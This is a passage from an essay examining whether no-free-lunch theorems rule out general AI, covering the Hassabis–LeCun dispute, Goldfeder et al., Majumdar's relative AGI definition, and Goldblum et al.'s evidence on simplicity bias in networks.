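Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means success across all computable environments. Hassabis counts an architecture as general if it is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems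 it is learning. He added that although the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

The two men therefore agree that finite systems must specialise, and much of their disagreement is about which systems to call "general". But Hassabis's claim about "learning anything computable" is too strong for a learner working alone, though reasonable for one whose teacher knows the answer. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any computation once taught the steps, but working out the steps from examples is harder. By Putnam's argument, every computable learner has some computable sequence that it never learns to predict, however much time and data it gets.

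Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that a learner's ability to represent the right answer is no reason to expect the learner to choose it. People often explain the success of neural networks by citing theorems that they can approximate any function, but histograms can do that too.

### Whether the theorem rules out AGI

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They examine popular definitions of AGI and reject them all. They call a definition infeasible if it covers everything computable, because by the no-free-lunch theorem no algorithm works best on every problem. They call a definition inconsistent if it covers something narrower, such as the tasks humans can do, because it applies the word "general" to something that isn't general.

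Hardly any definition could pass both tests, because one that names a class of tasks fails the second and one that names no class fails the first. This is the LessWrong commenter's thesis restated as an objection to the word "general". We learn little from it about what machines can do, since a machine that could do every human job would also fail to be general by this standard.

The infeasibility argument is weaker than it looks, because a method can be good at every problem without being the best at any of them. For example, "left first" isn't the best policy in both lever boxes, but it never loses more than one coin in either. If all problems count equally, specialists perform the same on average as generalists, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists.

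Weighting all problems equally also puts almost all the weight on problems that hardly ever arise. Suppose a rule must answer yes or no for objects with 20 yes-or-no features. The features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a complete table of answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Almost none of these tables can be described in many fewer bits. A rule that a doctor or a bank can write on one page takes perhaps 20,000 bits, so it belongs to a very small minority. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but this matters only if the other functions come up.

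They also call Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible, arguing that no finite system could have strong abilities in so many environments. But the definition scores an agent by a weighted sum over environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments accounts for 99.9% of the total. In principle, a finite table of AIXI's responses comes close to the top score.

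Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without using the theorem, that if we spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is true, but it leaves out what the tasks have in common. Suppose each task takes 37 hours to learn, including 30 hours for skills that all the tasks require. A student with 100 hours who starts from scratch each time can learn two tasks. One who learns the common skills once has 70 hours left, enough for ten tasks at 7 hours each. No finite amount of time is enough for infinitely many tasks, but the number a student can learn depends on how much the tasks share.

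Training a network on one task can also make it worse at another, because the tasks compete for the same parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this "negative transfer" and point out that some large models avoid it by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. They also cite AlphaFold, which was built only to predict protein structures and set a new standard of accuracy. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match it, unless it contained a part specialised for proteins.

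That seems plausible, but a system that contains many specialists and knows when to use each is general enough for most purposes. Goldfeder and colleagues favour combining specialists where necessary. Their goal for the field is a system that can learn to outdo humans at any human task and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They leave open how to decide what is useful, so someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

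### A definition with the blanks showing

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, keeps the word "general" but writes its context into the definition:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the agent, T is a family of tasks, and μ gives the probability of each task. Π scores the agent's performance, and B is its budget of computation, memory, data and time. An agent must meet nine conditions to qualify as AGI. For example, it must succeed on most tasks drawn from μ, adapt quickly to new ones, and benefit from experience with earlier ones. Majumdar holds that "this system is AGI" is undefined until someone specifies μ and B.

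Some of his theorems follow almost immediately from this definition. A system that translates well and drives badly can meet the conditions if every task is translation, but not if every task is driving, so whether it counts as general depends on μ. Similarly, if we can choose any μ, we can lower an agent's average score to its score on its worst task by choosing a μ that contains only that task.

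Two other results are weaker than Majumdar suggests. He says that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution μ can stop an agent from being general, but his proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent may fail on 10% of tasks and actually fails on 2%, shifting 5% of the probability to tasks it can't do leaves it within the limit. He also claims that an agent isn't robust if some change to the tasks lowers its performance on even one of them by more than the permitted amount. But if the definition allows such drops on 5% of tasks, a change that causes them on 1% is acceptable.

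Majumdar's theorem about transfer needs more than the definition. It assumes that the agent practises on *n* tasks drawn independently from μ. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average over all of μ is then at most

√(2I/n)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and I measures how much information the trained agent contains about the particular tasks it practised on. With 2,000 tasks and I = 10 (about 14 bits), the gap is at most 0.1. Majumdar concludes that when I is small, success in practice can't reliably establish broad transfer. The formula implies the opposite, because a smaller I makes the gap smaller. This supports the one-world reply as long as new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

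Majumdar's last main result relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can examine every other program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. He infers that no procedure can correctly certify every agent as general or not, and that an agent therefore can't rely on one to certify itself. The result requires agents and tasks to have finite descriptions, and either the number of tasks or the running time to be unlimited. If there are only 500 tasks and each has a time limit, a certifier can run the agent on all of them.

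Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors because they don't specify μ. This seems too strict. People can share a context without stating it, and those who argue about AGI often have in mind roughly the work that humans now do for pay. That is vague, and different weightings of that work would give different dates, but it isn't meaningless. The one-world reply in effect proposes its own μ, the distribution of tasks that come up in our world. Nobody can write that distribution down, so evidence about it has to come from samples.

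### What the data and the networks have in common

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this shared structure, using models that are now old, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They first tested whether real data look like a random draw from all possible data. Standard compression software reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program that restores the original. If all datasets of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing one this far would be less than 10^(−1,292,913,987). When they shuffled the data first, the compressed file was 836.7 megabytes, so the order of the data accounted for much of the saving. Shuffling a collection of recorded speech raised its compressed size only from 8.36 to 9.69 gigabytes.

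These odds rule out equal weights, but very little structure is enough to produce similar odds. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A good compressor can shorten a record of a million tosses by about 3%, or 29,000 bits. If every possible record had equal weight, the chance of saving that much would be below 10^(−8,000). Yet the only pattern in the record is that heads are more common than tails.

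Goldblum and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence on whether one method can work for different problems. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. The network predicted well even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, which was false here because the features had no spatial arrangement.

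To explain this, they used a bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data:

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*K* is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits and was trained on 100,000 examples, its error rate on new data is at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the training data, with 99% confidence. For the networks in the experiment, the guaranteed error rates were close to the actual ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions accounts for nearly all of the networks' success on these tables.

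They also tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have picked up its preference for simplicity from human writing. Another test therefore used untrained versions of an older model, GPT-2, with random parameters to generate a million ten-bit sequences. Repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 came up much more often than irregular ones. Repetition is only one kind of simplicity, but GPT-2's preference for it can't have come from training.

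Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a computer can choose the specialist for each problem. They calculate that if it picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, then with 99% confidence the model's error rate on further data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. In another experiment, they combined a small image network, which does well with little data, and a large one, which does well with a lot. With a penalty for relying on the large one, the combination did well in both cases. These results weaken the case for building a separate system for every problem, at least when new data come from the same source as the old.

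Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what the data are simple relative to, and why we should expect that simplicity to continue. Past success can't justify this expectation, because learning from past problems has its own no-free-lunch theorem.

They also survey newer work on why networks might favour simple functions. Buzaglo and others found that in wide networks, which have many units in each layer, an unexpectedly large share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If we try settings at random until one fits the data, we are therefore likely to get one of these functions. Jacot (2026) found that, under certain assumptions, a measure of parameter size in one type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't yet clear whether ordinary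 training keeps that measure small.

Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction using only the output of random programs. The networks did well on inputs they hadn't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data can't fully explain this, because any set of training data is compatible with any behaviour on new inputs. Some of the bias must come from the networks or the training method. They caution that a narrow network isn't the same as a short program, and that nobody has shown that networks favour all short programs.

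This newer work examines learners' preference for simple functions. That preference helps only where the true functions are simple in the same sense, and the evidence that this holds in the real world still comes from the problems people have tried.

### Problems nobody chose to test

People collect data where they expect to find a pattern and tend to give up when they don't find one, so those problems aren't a random sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 things it would like to predict. It tries a method on the 300 that look most promising and succeeds on 270, a success rate of 90%. If the method would work on only 70 of the other 700, its success rate across all 1,000 would be 34%.

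LeCun's remark about problems we can't imagine is the extreme version of this worry. We can't test it, because nobody can put an unimaginable problem into an experiment. But we can recognise milder cases. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals do well and humans don't. If humans wrote a list of tasks, they might easily leave it out.

Even a random sample can miss rare but important tasks. Majumdar's proofs use the fact that a task with probability ε is missing from *n* samples with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. If one flight in a hundred meets a dangerous storm, there is a 13% chance that 200 random test flights will include no such storm. An autopilot could then pass every test without anyone learning how it handles a dangerous storm.

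Adversaries raise a different problem. AISafety.info treats failure on sequences designed to trick a learner as an acceptable tradeoff for success, but our universe contains people who design them. For example, an email filter might learn to recognise fraud from millions of real messages, but a fraudster with a copy of the filter can reword a message until it gets through. The filter then fails because the fraudster knows how it works, even though the laws of physics haven't changed and the patterns it learned were real.

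Putnam's method builds a sequence that a given computable predictor never learns. We would hardly expect weather or rock formations to follow such a sequence, but a rival who wants us to fail has reason to produce one. With a copy of our program, the rival needs only a short extra program to do it, so a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't rule such rivals out.

Finally, agents can face different problems under the same physics. An ant can fall from a roof unharmed but get stuck in a drop of water, while a person can ignore the water but may be badly hurt by the fall. No fixed list of dangers is right for both. A method that learned from experience what to avoid could work for both, as long as the first mistake wasn't fatal.
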